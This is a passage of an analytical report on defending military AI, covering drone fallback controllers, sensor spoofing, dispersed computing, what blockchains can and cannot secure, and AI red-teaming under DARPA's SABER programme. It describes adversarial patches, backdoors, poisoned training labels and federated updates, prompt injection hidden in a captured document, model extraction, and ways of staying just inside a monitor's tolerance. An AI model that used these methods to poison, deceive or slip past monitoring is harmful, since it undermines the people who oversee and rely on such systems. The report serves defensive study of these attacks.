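A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 10 metres during the half-second switch and another 40 metres while braking at 5 metres per second squared, so d is 50 metres. The monitor must hand over control at least that far from the boundary, plus a margin for wind and measurement errors. The drone then stops before the boundary, whatever an adversarial patch or a backdoor makes the network do.

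The proof depends on knowing where the drone is. If a false satellite signal shifts its apparent position by 200 metres, the simple controller will work as proven but stop the drone in the wrong place. The method also doesn't extend to target recognition, since nobody can write a short, provable program that recognises a truck. The only simple backup for a doubtful target label is to withhold the attack and ask a person.

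Knight and Leveson describe two civilian systems of the 1980s that switched to a safe state when their two programs disagreed, without having to determine which program was right. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the wing flaps and slats, and a lasting disagreement disconnected the system so that the crew could land using backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red. Military systems often lack such a safe state. For example, an air-defence gun that stops firing leaves its crew exposed.

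Inertial navigation is a different kind of backup for satellite positioning. It measures the vehicle's own acceleration and rotation and calculates position from them, so a radio transmitter can't deceive it directly. Its errors grow, however. A constant error b in measured acceleration produces a position error of about

½bt²

after time t. With b = 0.01 metres per second squared, the error is 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. Better instruments drift more slowly but cost more. The drone can correct the drift by comparing camera images with a stored map, but this brings back a vision model that the enemy may be able to fool.

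Inertial drift also helps a patient attacker avoid detection. A monitor that compares satellite and inertial positions must tolerate differences as large as the normal drift, or it would raise constant false alarms. An attacker can move the false satellite position slowly enough to stay within that tolerance. The danger is greater if the software uses satellite fixes to correct the inertial estimate, because the false signal then corrupts the backup too.

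Manual procedures differ from the AI more than any other backup does. Analysts can examine images without a model's labels, and a crew can navigate by map. But RAND assumed that people could examine only a small percentage of the intelligence its scenario produced. A headquarters that falls back on manual work therefore has to decide in advance which tasks its staff will drop. Staff also need regular practice without the AI, or they will be slow and make many errors when they have to work manually.

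### Provoking a needless fallback

Every fallback gives the enemy another way to succeed. If a drone returns home whenever its sensors disagree, dazzling one camera may protect a convoy as well as any adversarial patch could. Where people review a model's reports, a flood of decoys can protect a target by overwhelming the reviewers.

A delay before switching makes false alarms harder to provoke, and the A310 used one for its flaps. But the delay also gives a real attack more time. A drone that flies at 20 metres per second and waits two seconds before reacting to a disagreement travels 40 metres under the control of a system that may be compromised. Engineers therefore have to set the delay for each task.

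Some attackers may try to force a switch to the backup because it is easier to defeat, as the older model was in Anthropic's coding tests. An attacker could similarly jam a drone's satellite receiver, then show false landmarks to the camera that takes over. The backup needs tests as demanding as the main system's, including tests that begin with a forced switch.

Partial fallback, in which a system gives up only some of its functions, limits what an enemy can gain. Zhou and colleagues recommend that software estimate each sensor's current reliability and give the others more weight when one deteriorates. A drone with a dazzled camera could then keep watching by radar and lose only its permission to attack. The software could also start relying on the camera again once its readings have matched those of the other sensors for a while, so that a brief disturbance doesn't end the mission.

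Designers must also test whether the switch to fallback works. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, recommends making a model fail with a simulated backdoor attack to check that the monitor detects the failure. Testers should also try to trigger fallback in a healthy system by disturbing it just enough to set off the alarms.

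### Computing in more than one place

Redundant models do not help if they all run in the same building and it is destroyed. TechRadar's *‘Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity’* describes the large data centres in the Middle East as easy targets for cheap missiles, and cites the war with Iran as a lesson. It reports that Palantir has begun to deploy shipping containers full of Nvidia hardware, which can provide computing power near the front.

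Dispersal makes a total loss much less likely, though it doesn't reduce the average loss. Suppose any site has a 10 percent chance of being destroyed in a given month. An army with one data centre has a 10 percent chance of losing all its capacity. If it spreads that capacity evenly across ten containers, and strikes on them are independent, it still loses a tenth on average, and there is a 65 percent chance that it loses at least one container. But the chance of losing more than half falls to about 1 in 7,000. As with the detectors, these figures may not hold if failures share a cause. Ten containers that rely on one satellite link or fuel convoy, or receive the same faulty software update, may all stop together.

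Local computing goes further by putting the model on the vehicle. Andreas Hellander, head of the Swedish-founded software company Scaleout, told TechRadar that a disconnected unit can keep using its last approved model and store its detections until the link returns. A drone that loses contact should follow a rule its operators approved beforehand, such as finishing a limited task, returning, holding its position or landing. Hellander warns that targeting from partial or outdated information is risky, and he favours central coordination when available and limited local powers otherwise.

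Scaleout sells software for this purpose, so Hellander has a commercial interest in the approach. The practical evidence in the interview is also modest. In a demonstration with BAE Systems Bofors, Scaleout's software ran on board a system at −18°C without a connection, which shows that the equipment can work in the cold but does not show that it can resist an enemy.

Spare computers help keep a service running when others are destroyed, much as the copies of a blockchain protect records from loss. But they don't correct a model's mistakes, because every copy of the same weights makes the same ones.

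### Weight, power, training and new targets

On a small drone, every processor draws on the same limited energy supply as the motors, sensors and radio. If a drone uses 150 watts to fly and a second processor adds 15, its endurance drops by about 9 percent, from an hour to roughly 55 minutes, before counting the extra weight. Adding radar, a better inertial unit or more cooling would shorten the flight further. A commander might prefer two simple drones to one with a full set of backups, especially if the enemy shoots down many drones.

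Ground units have more room, but they need generators, fuel and maintenance staff for each dispersed server. Two detectors that don't share training data need twice as much labelled material in total, or each has to train on less, which is what hurt RAND's spare models. Each also needs its own tests and updates. Crews have to learn both the normal system and its fallback, and practise switching from one to the other.

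Extra components also create more places to attack. Knight and Leveson note that redundancy can lower a system's reliability, because there is more equipment to fail. A second sensor adds another signal that an enemy can falsify. The fusion software becomes a single point of failure for all the sensors. Ten containers give a thief ten copies of the weights to look for instead of one.

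## What blockchains can and cannot secure

Spare models and sensors help when one of them fails, but they don't show whether somebody has altered the records they rely on. Researchers and some military offices have proposed using blockchains to detect such changes. A blockchain is a shared record whose entries are linked by cryptographic hashes, and several parties must agree before a new entry is added. This makes it very hard to change old entries secretly. However, many attacks on military AI don't involve changing records, and an army can often get the same protection with simpler tools.

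### What supporters propose

The most common proposal concerns training data. *Blockchain As a Platform For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency* (2025) suggests logging who provided each dataset, when an AI system used it and any changes made, along with every version of the model. *Blockchain-Enabled Artificial Intelligence and AI Agents for Secure Data Sharing* (2026) describes the need as greatest where data is spread across organisations that distrust one another.

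Other supporters want to record what an AI system decides. *A Blockchain-Monitored Agentic AI Architecture for Trusted Perception-Reasoning-Action Pipelines* (2025) proposes doing this with smart contracts, which are programs that all the blockchain's computers run and check. The contract applies its rules while the agent is deciding, whereas most earlier designs allow only an audit afterwards. Further proposals use blockchains to train models jointly without a central server and to coordinate swarms of robots or drones.

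Military trials have been modest. The US Army tested a blockchain for tracking aid to Ukraine as it passed between depots, shipping firms and foreign units, according to Breaking Defense's *Blockchain, big data and genAI* (2025). Officials said the pilot had proved itself, but gave no measurements and declined to say when it began or how long it lasted. CoinGeek's *US Navy partners with Veridat to commercialize blockchain* describes a Navy system, PARANOID, that checks software for unauthorised changes as developers write it. Blockworks' *Defense Dept. Explores Crypto Use Cases With Blockchain Startup Constellation* reports that an Air Force contract that began in 2019 with the start-up Constellation led to a prototype.

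The closest case to a working AI system is eJARVIS, which analyses energy and utility data from air bases. The Air Force authorised it in early 2024 and later cleared it for more sensitive unclassified data, according to the Department of the Air Force's *Air Force advances secure AI capabilities with IL5 approval for VIA’s eJARVIS*. Its blockchain records the data, prompts and responses for later review. The maker, VIA, advertises "robust anti-manipulation capabilities". The approval shows the Air Force accepts the risk of using the software, but none of these accounts reports how a military blockchain performed against an attacker.

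### Hashes, signatures and linked blocks

Suppose four organisations share a training set, and a contractor adds a labelled photograph to it.

1. The contractor's software computes a hash of the photograph and its label. The widely used function SHA-256 produces a 256-bit number. Changing one pixel gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash.
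2. The contractor signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone who has the matching public key can confirm the signature.
3. One organisation's computer, called a node, gathers new entries into block k. It computes the block's hash Bₖ from those entries and the hash of the previous block: Bₖ = H(Bₖ₋₁, entriesₖ).
4. The nodes vote on the block. If enough approve, each adds it to its own copy of the chain.

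The photograph usually stays in ordinary storage because it is large. *DeFi TrustBoost* (2025), a design for financial decisions, likewise keeps files in the cloud and their hashes on a blockchain. A file whose hash has no match on the blockchain has probably been tampered with.

If an intruder edits an entry in block 5, that block's hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in block 6. The intruder could recompute block 6 and all later blocks, which takes an ordinary computer very little time on a chain of this kind, so the links alone give little protection. The intruder fails because the other three organisations hold copies that end in a different hash.

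### Four nodes and one traitor

Voting is harder than it sounds, because a malicious node can send different messages to different partners. If n nodes vote and f of them are malicious, a protocol can guarantee agreement only if

n ≥ 3f + 1.

This condition applies when messages can arrive arbitrarily late, as they can on a jammed radio network. The malicious nodes may refuse to vote, so the honest ones can't wait for more than n − f votes. Any two groups of n − f voters have at least n − 2f members in common. An honest node votes only once, so two conflicting blocks can't both be approved if at least one common member is honest. Guaranteeing an honest common member requires n − 2f ≥ f + 1, which gives the condition.

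With four nodes and one traitor, a block needs three votes. Suppose the traitor, D, sends block X to A and B but a conflicting block Y to C. A and B vote for X, and C votes for Y. Even if D votes for both, X gets three votes and Y only two. If D votes for neither, both blocks fail, and after a delay another node proposes a block that A, B and C can approve without D.

Three nodes can't guarantee a shared history if one of them is a traitor. A block can require at most two votes, since the traitor might stay silent. The traitor, D, could then approve block X with A and a conflicting block Y with B, leaving the two honest organisations with different histories.

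The condition limits how many nodes can be malicious, whatever the cause. If all four nodes run the same faulty software, one attack may take over all of them, which is another common-cause failure.

### A perfect record of a false label

Now suppose the contractor's photograph is poisoned. It shows a tank with a small coloured square in one corner, and its label reads "military truck". The software hashes it correctly, the signature is valid, and all four nodes approve the block. A year later, an auditor recomputes the hash and confirms that nobody has changed the photograph or its label, but this check cannot detect that the label was wrong from the start.

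The ledger proves that the entry has not changed since the contractor made it, but it can't prove that the entry was true. This is called the oracle problem, an oracle being any outside source that supplies facts to a blockchain. The nodes can check a signature or a sum, but they can't check what was in front of a camera. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by blockchain researchers, states that a blockchain offers "integrity of claims, not verification of their truth".

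Cameras that sign each picture as they take it do not solve the problem. Allen and colleagues point out that someone can display an AI-generated image on a good screen and photograph it with such a camera, which will sign the result as authentic. An army can also paint misleading red stars on its vehicles in peacetime, and the camera will sign photographs of those too.

A truthful record of the training data would still not show how the model behaves. Behaviour also depends on the training procedure, which usually involves chance, so an auditor can't repeat the training and expect the same weights. Allen and colleagues add that there is no generally effective method for finding planted backdoors, even when the auditor has access to the weights.

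The record does become useful once somebody discovers the fraud, because the contractor can't easily deny having signed the entries.

### Robots as witnesses

Some proponents reply that several independent witnesses could check each fact before it enters the ledger. Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Swarm Oracle*, tested this with 12 small robots that had to agree on the colour of a landmark. Each robot backed its report with a deposit of reputation tokens. Once the deposits on a proposal exceeded two-thirds of the tokens available for it, a smart contract accepted or rejected it by weighted majority. Robots that voted with the minority lost their deposits to the others.

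In 160 trials with real robots, one to four of the 12 robots attacked the swarm by lying, refusing to vote or obstructing the others. The swarm never agreed on a false answer. In 400 longer simulated trials with four attackers, it failed five times, and the attackers ended up with more than 60 percent of the tokens. Pacheco and colleagues describe four as the limit for 12 robots, but n ≥ 3f + 1 allows only three. Four attackers start with a third of the tokens, half of the two-thirds needed for a decision, so a single mistake by an honest robot can give them the majority.

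Some attackers interfered physically, parking in front of the landmark to form a wall and shining blue lights to spoil the other robots' view. They lost reputation more slowly than robots that combined lying with abstaining, and Pacheco and colleagues call protection against such attacks an open problem. The problem is serious for an army because its enemy controls much of the scene. If a painted truck deceives the camera on every honest drone, the drones will agree on the wrong answer and record it on the blockchain.

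Another weakness is that smart contracts are open, so attackers can read the rules and work around them. In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) simulated robots that estimated what fraction of a floor was white. The true value was 0.25. An earlier contract rejected any estimate more than 0.10 from the swarm's average. Every robot could read that limit, so the attackers reported values 0.09 below the average and gradually pulled the average towards zero.

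Zakir and colleagues instead let each robot use its own private test to decide whom to accuse. The contract only counts the accusations and expels any robot that at least half the voters name. Newcomers must submit a set number of valid estimates before they can vote. In one experiment, attackers kept joining an honest swarm of 12 until they made up as much as 80 percent of it. When newcomers needed ten valid estimates, the attackers' share fell below a third after the influx stopped. When newcomers needed only one, attackers took over completely in some cases and voted out honest robots, which could stall the blockchain.

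This method suits swarms that anyone may join. An army that owns all its drones can give each one a key before take-off and reject any drone without one.

### Attacks that change no record

A blockchain can't prevent evasion attacks, which alter the scene in front of the sensor and leave the ledger intact. If a drone's model mistakes a striped truck for scrub, the blockchain can still hold an accurate record of the image, the model's version and the wrong answer. That record may help investigators later.

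A blockchain would also record a prompt injection attack as a series of valid entries. In the example of the planner at the river, the ledger would contain the fuel list with its hidden instruction, the planner's question and the summary that omitted the engineer company. A smart contract could block a forbidden action, such as sending the summary to an outside address, but ordinary software can apply the same rule without waiting for the network to reach consensus.

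A blockchain could help someone copy a model. If the ledger stores full prompts and responses, every node holds data that could be used for model extraction, and an insider at the least secure partner could copy that data without sending any suspicious queries. Recording only hashes avoids this, but investigators must then store the text elsewhere. With either design, queries to a captured drone never reach the ledger.

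A blockchain entry also does not prove that a particular model produced a particular answer. Allen and colleagues note that such proof requires either special hardware that protects the computation or cryptographic methods that take a lot of computing power. Both can work without a blockchain.

### Federated learning without a central server

In federated learning, each participant trains a model on its own data and shares only the resulting weights. This appeals to armed forces because drones can learn from one another without sending all their footage. Thomas (2026), in *Synthetic and federated training*, reports growing military interest in battlefield learning for drones. Normally a central server combines the weights, so an intruder on that server could replace every participant's model.

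*SkyTrust* (2025) replaces the server with a smart contract. Its drones learn to assess each other's trustworthiness from signs such as response times and communication patterns.

1. Each drone i trains a model on its own dataset Dᵢ, which gives it weights θᵢ.
2. It shares θᵢ through the blockchain.
3. The contract computes an average in which larger datasets count for more: θ = Σᵢ (|Dᵢ| / Σⱼ |Dⱼ|) · θᵢ.
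4. The drones receive the combined weights θ.

Nobody can secretly replace the result of step 3, but a malicious drone can still corrupt its inputs. Suppose ten drones have 1,000 examples each, so each contributes a tenth of the average. If one falsely reports 9,000 examples, its share rises to 9,000/18,000, or half. It could also report the true number and exaggerate the change in its weights tenfold. The contract will correctly calculate an average from these poisoned inputs unless something else checks them first.

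One remedy is a stricter rule for combining the weights. *Krum Federated Chain (KFC)* (2025) pairs a blockchain with Krum, a rule that selects the update closest to most of the others. Krum resists the false update, and it also works on an ordinary server without a blockchain. However, it can also reject a genuine update from a drone that has seen something new, such as the first striped trucks.

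Sharing weights through a blockchain also takes bandwidth. If 20 drones each sent a new version of a 6-megabyte target detector, every node that stored them would receive 120 megabytes per round. That would take 16 minutes over a one-megabit-per-second radio link.

### Stolen keys, faulty software and concentrated control

An enemy who captures a drone may recover its secret key and sign false entries with it. The nodes will accept them, because a signature shows which key was used, not who used it. Partners can revoke the key once they know about the theft, but the earlier entries stay, and somebody has to work out which ones the enemy made. In a network of four nodes, an enemy who steals two node keys can break the guarantee that the nodes will agree.

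Software faults can undo a blockchain without any theft. DARPA hired the security company Trail of Bits to examine how decentralised blockchains were (DARPA, 2022). The resulting study, *Are Blockchains Decentralized?* (Sultanik, Remie and colleagues, 2022), describes two failures from 2021. An update to a programming tool temporarily crippled the Polkadot network, and someone exploited a flaw in the most popular Ethereum software to split the Ethereum chain in two. In June 2021, 21 percent of Bitcoin's nodes were running an old version with a known vulnerability.

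Sultanik and colleagues also counted how many parties would have to collude to disrupt each network. They found that it would take four for Bitcoin, and for Ethereum two in January 2021 and three in April 2022. These counts are now out of date, and Ethereum has since replaced the mining system behind its figures. Their finding that the people who maintain a blockchain's software can change its history still applies. Ethereum's developers did so openly in 2016 to reverse a large theft.

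A private military blockchain can be more centralised still. In *MilitaryChain*, Kalibbala, Ahakonye and colleagues propose a blockchain for routing messages between drones, satellites and bases. All the voting nodes are trusted military bases, and whoever installs the smart contract receives administrator rights. If one army controls every node, it already has the common administrator that blockchains were invented to avoid. Kalibbala and colleagues also wrongly call their keys safe against quantum computers; a sufficiently powerful one could calculate the secret key from the public key.

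### Voting over contested radio links

If each of n nodes sends its vote to all the others, one round takes n(n − 1) messages. That is 12 for four nodes, 380 for 20 and 9,900 for 100. Some protocols need fewer, but all need most of the nodes to stay in contact. A network of ten nodes that tolerates three compromised nodes needs seven votes for each block, so a jammer that cuts off four nodes stops all new entries without breaking any cryptography.

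Weston, Willard and Wang (2019), in *Performance of blockchain technology on DoD tactical networks*, ran Ethereum on an emulated military mobile network and found that its protocols generated so much traffic that they might limit its use there. *BLOWN* (2021) explains that most consensus methods assume an internet-like network, whereas radio messages collide and an enemy can jam them. Knudsen (2021), in *Consensus in Blockchain Systems with Low Network Throughput*, compared 25 consensus methods. Those that depend on messages arriving on time could not provide the expected integrity on poor networks, while those designed for unpredictable delays looked more robust.

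A small private blockchain needs none of Bitcoin's enormous computation, as proponents point out, but the published tests don't show that it would survive jamming. Kalibbala and colleagues simulated up to 20 nodes on a single workstation and lost no messages. They report an average delay of 0.025 seconds in their summary, but their detailed results for 20 nodes show delays of 0.26 to 0.68 seconds for delivering a message. Finding a route took about 6.2 seconds, during which a drone flying at 20 metres per second would travel 124 metres.

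A drone could instead sign its own log during the flight and submit the log's hash after landing. The blockchain would then have no part in urgent decisions, and jamming would only delay the entry.

### Deleting a misplaced secret

Permanence is a drawback when someone enters information by mistake. If an officer pastes a secret report into a ledger shared with five partners, each partner has a copy within seconds. Deleting the text changes the block's hash and breaks the link to the next block. All the partners must then agree to rewrite the chain and trust one another to destroy their old copies and backups.

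The Army's logistics pilot avoided much of this problem because its blockchain stored only encrypted keys to the tracking data. The files themselves were in ordinary storage, where an administrator could delete one and make its key useless.

A bare hash can still reveal a short secret. If an entry contains the hash of a ten-digit map reference, a computer that tests a billion hashes per second would find the reference within ten seconds, because only 10 billion such references exist. The usual precaution is to add a long random number to the secret before hashing, store the number with the file, and delete both together.

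### A signed log with one keeper

An army can use a signed manifest to protect its own training data. The manifest is a list of files and their hashes, signed by the office responsible. Anyone with the public key can check a file against the list, even on an offline laptop. The office could later sign a different list, but anyone who kept the first one could expose the change.

For data that grows every day, an append-only log works better. One body keeps the log, links each entry to the earlier ones by hash, and regularly gives outside auditors a signed copy of the latest hash. If the keeper later alters an old entry, the log no longer produces the hash that the auditors hold. Allen and colleagues cite certificate transparency, which uses such logs to record the certificates that identify websites. If the log arranges its hashes in a tree, proving that a log of a million entries contains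 a particular one takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, which even a poor radio link can carry.

A dishonest log keeper can still cheat in two ways, by refusing to record an entry or by showing different logs to different auditors. Signed receipts for submitted entries expose the refusal, and auditors who compare the hashes of their logs will discover that the logs differ.

| | Signed manifest | Append-only log | Private blockchain |
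|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what goes in | One office | One keeper | The members' nodes, by vote |
| What exposes a later change | An old copy of the manifest | An earlier signed hash held by an auditor | The other members' copies |
| What stops new entries | Loss of the office or its key | Loss or refusal of the keeper | Loss of contact with about a third of the nodes |
| A false entry | Stays | Stays | Stays |

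### When partners share no administrator

A blockchain is useful when several parties write to the same record, none will let another keep it, and they need to agree on a single order of events. They must also be able to tolerate some delay.

Coalitions sometimes meet these conditions. González, García and Monzon Baeza propose a blockchain for networks that several nations run together. It would manage access policies, cryptographic keys and audit records, and leave urgent tactical messages to other systems. Suppose one nation learns that an enemy has stolen a key and wants every partner to reject that key. If a single ally kept the list of valid keys, it could delay the change or deny having received the request. With four national nodes, the other three can approve the revocation without that ally, and all will agree on the order of the messages. González and colleagues report acceptable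 delays and energy use in a proof of concept, though not in a deployed coalition network.

The same arrangement could help after a mistaken strike. If three armies dispute which version of a target record each received, matching copies in four countries would be better evidence than one ally's database, though they would not show whether the original report was true.

Partners should first ask whether they would all accept a log kept by an alliance headquarters and checked by auditors from each nation. Such a log would be cheaper to run and easier to repair than a blockchain. If there are only two armies, voting adds nothing, because a system with n = 2 cannot tolerate even one traitor. Each army can instead countersign the other's log and keep a copy.

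## Penetration testing and AI red-teaming

Attacking an AI system before the enemy does is the direct way to find out whether a drone would overlook a painted truck, or whether an assistant would obey an instruction hidden in a captured document. Signed logs and blockchains can't show this, though they can reveal that somebody has changed a record. Armed forces have tested their computer networks this way for decades, but they have much less practice at attacking AI.

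### Three kinds of authorised attack

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to find and exploit technical weaknesses within a set scope, for example a list of servers over two weeks. The testers report every flaw they exploited, and the system's owner repairs what it can.

A red team is a group authorised to act as the enemy. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) cites a definition from NIST, the American standards institute, in which a red team improves security by demonstrating what successful attacks would do and what works for the defenders, known as the blue team. A cyber red team starts with a goal, such as delaying a supply convoy, and looks for any way to achieve it. Because it may need only one flaw to do so, it may miss many others.

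An AI red team also acts as the enemy, but it tries to make the AI itself go wrong. It may need a printer or a radio transmitter to do this, as well as a computer.

| | Penetration test | Cyber red team | AI red team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Listed machines or software | A mission and the computers behind it | The model and everything that trains or feeds it |
| Usual starting access | Often an account and documents from the owner | Roughly what a real enemy would have | Anything from full knowledge of the model to none |
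| What counts as success | An exploited technical flaw | Harm to the mission | A wrong output that harms the mission |

Suppose penetration testers, a cyber red team and an AI red team all test the same reconnaissance drone, and each breaks into its crew's maintenance laptop. The penetration testers report the flaw that let them in. The cyber red team uses the laptop to ground the fleet. The AI red team copies the target detector's weights, uses them to compute an adversarial patch, and checks whether the patch makes the detector miss a truck. If the crew had secured the laptop perfectly, the first two teams might have found nothing, but the detector could still have missed a truck in unfamiliar paint.

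### Six phases, since retired

The Pentagon's 2020 guidebook on cybersecurity testing divided the work into six phases, which Bastian reproduces in his slides for DARPA's test programme.

1. Understand the cybersecurity requirements.
2. Characterise the attack surface, meaning all the points where an attacker could reach the system.
3. Cooperative vulnerability identification. Testers and developers look for flaws together while repairs are still cheap.
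4. Adversarial developmental testing. Testers act as the enemy against a system that is still in development.
5. Cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment. Testers look for flaws again, this time in the conditions where troops will use the system.
6. Adversarial assessment. A red team attacks while a unit tries to carry out its mission with the system.

Cooperative work came before each adversarial phase because red teams are scarce, and one that quickly gets in through an obvious flaw learns little about the rest of the system.

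Numbered phases also made it easy to treat testing as something a programme could finish. DAU, the Pentagon's university for people who buy and test equipment, announced that new guidance would drop terms such as "adversarial cybersecurity DT&E" and replace the six phases with a repeating cycle of planning, preparing, executing, evaluating and reporting. The Pentagon official Sarah Standard (2025) summarised the new approach as "Test-fix-test" in *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience*.

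That approach became binding in February 2026 with the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026). The manual requires that testers be independent of the developers and that cyber testing take place before every decision to authorise a system. Fielded systems need further tests when they change. Testers may mix cooperative and adversarial work in one event, often called purple teaming, but must keep the two from interfering with each other.

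Standard's slides show how a team might choose what to attack first. They use an invented system for managing emergency vehicles and score each entry point from 1 to 5 on how feasible an attack is and how capable the enemy is. The USB ports score 4 for enemy capability but only 1 for feasibility, because they are disabled and filled with epoxy. The suppliers of the vehicle equipment score 5 on both. A team with limited time would therefore start with the suppliers. For a military AI system, the same reasoning would often lead a team to start with whoever provided the base model and the training data.

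### The phases that AI lacked

In March 2025 Bastian compared the six cyber phases with AI security testing. Only the first three had equivalents, and these were weaker. Testers "conceptualised" the requirements and the attack surface instead of understanding them, and they searched for flaws in isolation. The last three phases, including both adversarial ones, had no equivalent. The Pentagon was already retiring the six phases by then, but AI security testing still lacked equivalents for much of the work they covered.

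Bastian listed four reasons for it. No Pentagon organisation had proper guidelines for certifying and employing AI red teams. Teams had no test ground where they could combine physical and digital attacks, the available tools were inadequate, and nobody had worked out procedures for linking several attacks into a sequence.

His statement that such testing "does not exist" is more accurate about practice than about the rules. Three months earlier, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) had required survivability tests of AI-enabled systems to include poisoning, evasion, extraction and "interrogation", which means querying a model for information. The requirement was issued before the people, tools and ranges needed to meet it were available.

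The 2024 manual also has two gaps. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until test procedures for them mature, so as issued it doesn't cover language models like those the Pentagon put on its classified networks. Its glossary also defines extraction as using AI to retrieve information or features from data, which is an ordinary use of AI and unrelated to stealing a model. A test team that followed this definition literally could mark extraction as tested without ever trying to copy the model.

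The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) appeared in February 2025. In September, the department followed it with a guidebook on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025), which lists adversarial testing and continuous testing among its methods. Standard also promised that an online appendix on cyber tests of AI-enabled systems would appear in August 2025. By the end of the year, the Pentagon had much more guidance than testing experience.

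Conventional penetration testing is still necessary. In 2023 the National Academies advised the US Air Force to add attacks on the AI component to its cybersecurity tests. They also called strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, "probably most", adversarial attacks.

### SABER: a vehicle, then a drone

DARPA's response to the four shortages is Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a two-year programme to build a model AI red team. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* reports that Bastian, who manages SABER, wants tests to cover the whole pipeline. The red team may therefore attack at any of the eight points in his diagram.

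The programme tests the hypothesis that a red team combining physical, AI, cyber and electronic attacks can assess battlefield systems better than a team without those techniques. The attacks can support one another. For example, a cyber attack might obtain a model's weights, which an engineer then uses to compute an adversarial patch, while a transmitter disturbs a second sensor that would have revealed the deception. Bastian's solicitation for the programme calls such a sequence an AI kill chain.

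Three groups take part. Companies and laboratories build the attack tools, and one contractor combines them into a toolkit. Blue teams supply existing vehicles and drones. A government team plans the exercises and carries out the attacks. According to DARPA's *SABER*, the systems under test could enter service within one to three years.

In the first exercise, an unmanned ground vehicle drives itself across rough terrain to a goal. It is likely to carry ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, lidar and radar. The blue team tries to raise its average speed and the red team tries to lower it. Speed is a sensible measure because an attack can make the vehicle fail without crashing it, for example by making it brake so often for obstacles that aren't there that it arrives too late to be useful.

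The second exercise uses an autonomous drone with rotors, and the red team tries to make its reconnaissance or strike missions fail. The drone probably has only cameras, so there are fewer sensors to deceive, but it can approach from any direction. The ground vehicle follows more predictable paths, which makes it easier to place a patch where the vehicle will see it from the intended angle. DARPA chose two different systems hoping that attacks that work on both will also work on new systems.

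Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments of at least a week each, in months one, three, six and nine. In the first experiment, the red team uses only existing tools, which gives a baseline. The contractors then have two or three months between experiments to improve their tools. The whole programme takes 24 months, including four months of preparation and two for writing up.

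Under the solicitation's rules, the red team may break into the vehicle's computer to steal the model's weights, or to alter them so that the vehicle steers wrongly. It may not take over the steering directly, because that would work on any hacked vehicle, with or without AI. The red team is also not guaranteed passwords, backdoors planted in advance or a copy of the weights.

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the experiments will compare four levels of access: white-box, grey-box (partial knowledge), black-box and "hidden-box", in which the attacker apparently can't even query the model. This fits the solicitation only if the red team gets more information in some runs than in others, or steals it. The comparison could be among the programme's most useful results. RAND found that secrecy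 gave a small image classifier little protection, but nobody has published a similar measurement for a moving vehicle with five kinds of sensor.

The red team can also test poisoning under realistic conditions. It may corrupt data that the blue team could use for retraining, but DARPA does not guarantee that the blue team will use it, so the red team faces the same uncertainty as a real attacker would.

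SABER doesn't test language models, and even complete success would reveal little about the assistants and targeting tools that headquarters staff use. DARPA also says it "is not interested in defense", so others would have to fix the vulnerabilities SABER finds, although the red team will share what it learns with the blue teams.

### Scoring an attack

DARPA judges the red team by a score that rises as attacks become more damaging, quicker and cheaper:

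R = 1 / (θP·P + θT·T + θC·C).

P is the share of normal performance that the system keeps under attack, so a low P is good for the attacker. T and C are the time and cost of creating and delivering the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1. The three weights θ add up to 1 and set how much each factor counts. DARPA planned to settle the scaling after the baseline experiment, and it may use different weights for the vehicle and the drone.

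The next table uses invented attacks and equal weights of one third.

| Attack | P | T | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.50 |
| More damaging and quicker | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 3.33 |
| Quicker and cheaper, but no more damaging | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3.33 |
| Instant, free and useless | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |

The second attack scores 33 percent higher than the baseline. DARPA wants increases of 10 percent by month three, 20 percent by month six and 40 percent by month nine, so this attack would meet the six-month target but not the final one.

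The third attack earns the same score without doing any more harm to the vehicle. The useless attack in the last row scores higher than a baseline that destroys 60 percent of the system's performance. DARPA can avoid this by weighting P more heavily. In this example, any weight above 0.4, with the rest split equally between time and cost, puts the useless attack below the baseline. Because R depends so much on the weights, a reader of SABER's results would also need P, T and C separately.

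Bastian's slides define P as a "negative" measure taken under attack divided by a positive one taken without it. This works for the vehicle, where both measures are average speeds, but not for the drone, where the negative measure is the mission failure rate and the positive one is the success rate. Suppose a drone completes 80 percent of its missions normally and 20 percent under attack. The slides' formula gives 0.8/0.8 = 1, as if the attack had no effect. A harmless attack, which leaves the failure rate at 20 percent, gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and so appears more effective than the damaging one. The solicitation instead divides performance under attack by performance without it, which gives 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for the damaging attack and 1 for the harmless one.

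The slides also call 1/R a proxy for operational security risk, but 1/R falls as attacks get better, so a low value would mean a high risk. R itself measures the attackers' progress. If it rises by 40 percent, the red team has improved, but a commander still doesn't know whether the drone is safe enough to use.

### The wait for results

No results from SABER were public by early December 2026. DARPA had planned to start the programme in early November 2025, but one contract, worth $4.7 million, dates from 1 February 2026, according to an award notice. In May, Kitware (2026), an American software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract for work on attacks in the physical world.

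If the 24 months began in February, the vehicle exercise would run from about June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise until late 2027. The public may not learn much even then, because much of the work is secret and contractors need DARPA's approval before they publish anything. Bastian said in March 2025 that nobody had practically demonstrated adversarial attacks in operational settings, and his own programme has not yet publicly demonstrated one.

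### Older tests, crowds and automated attackers

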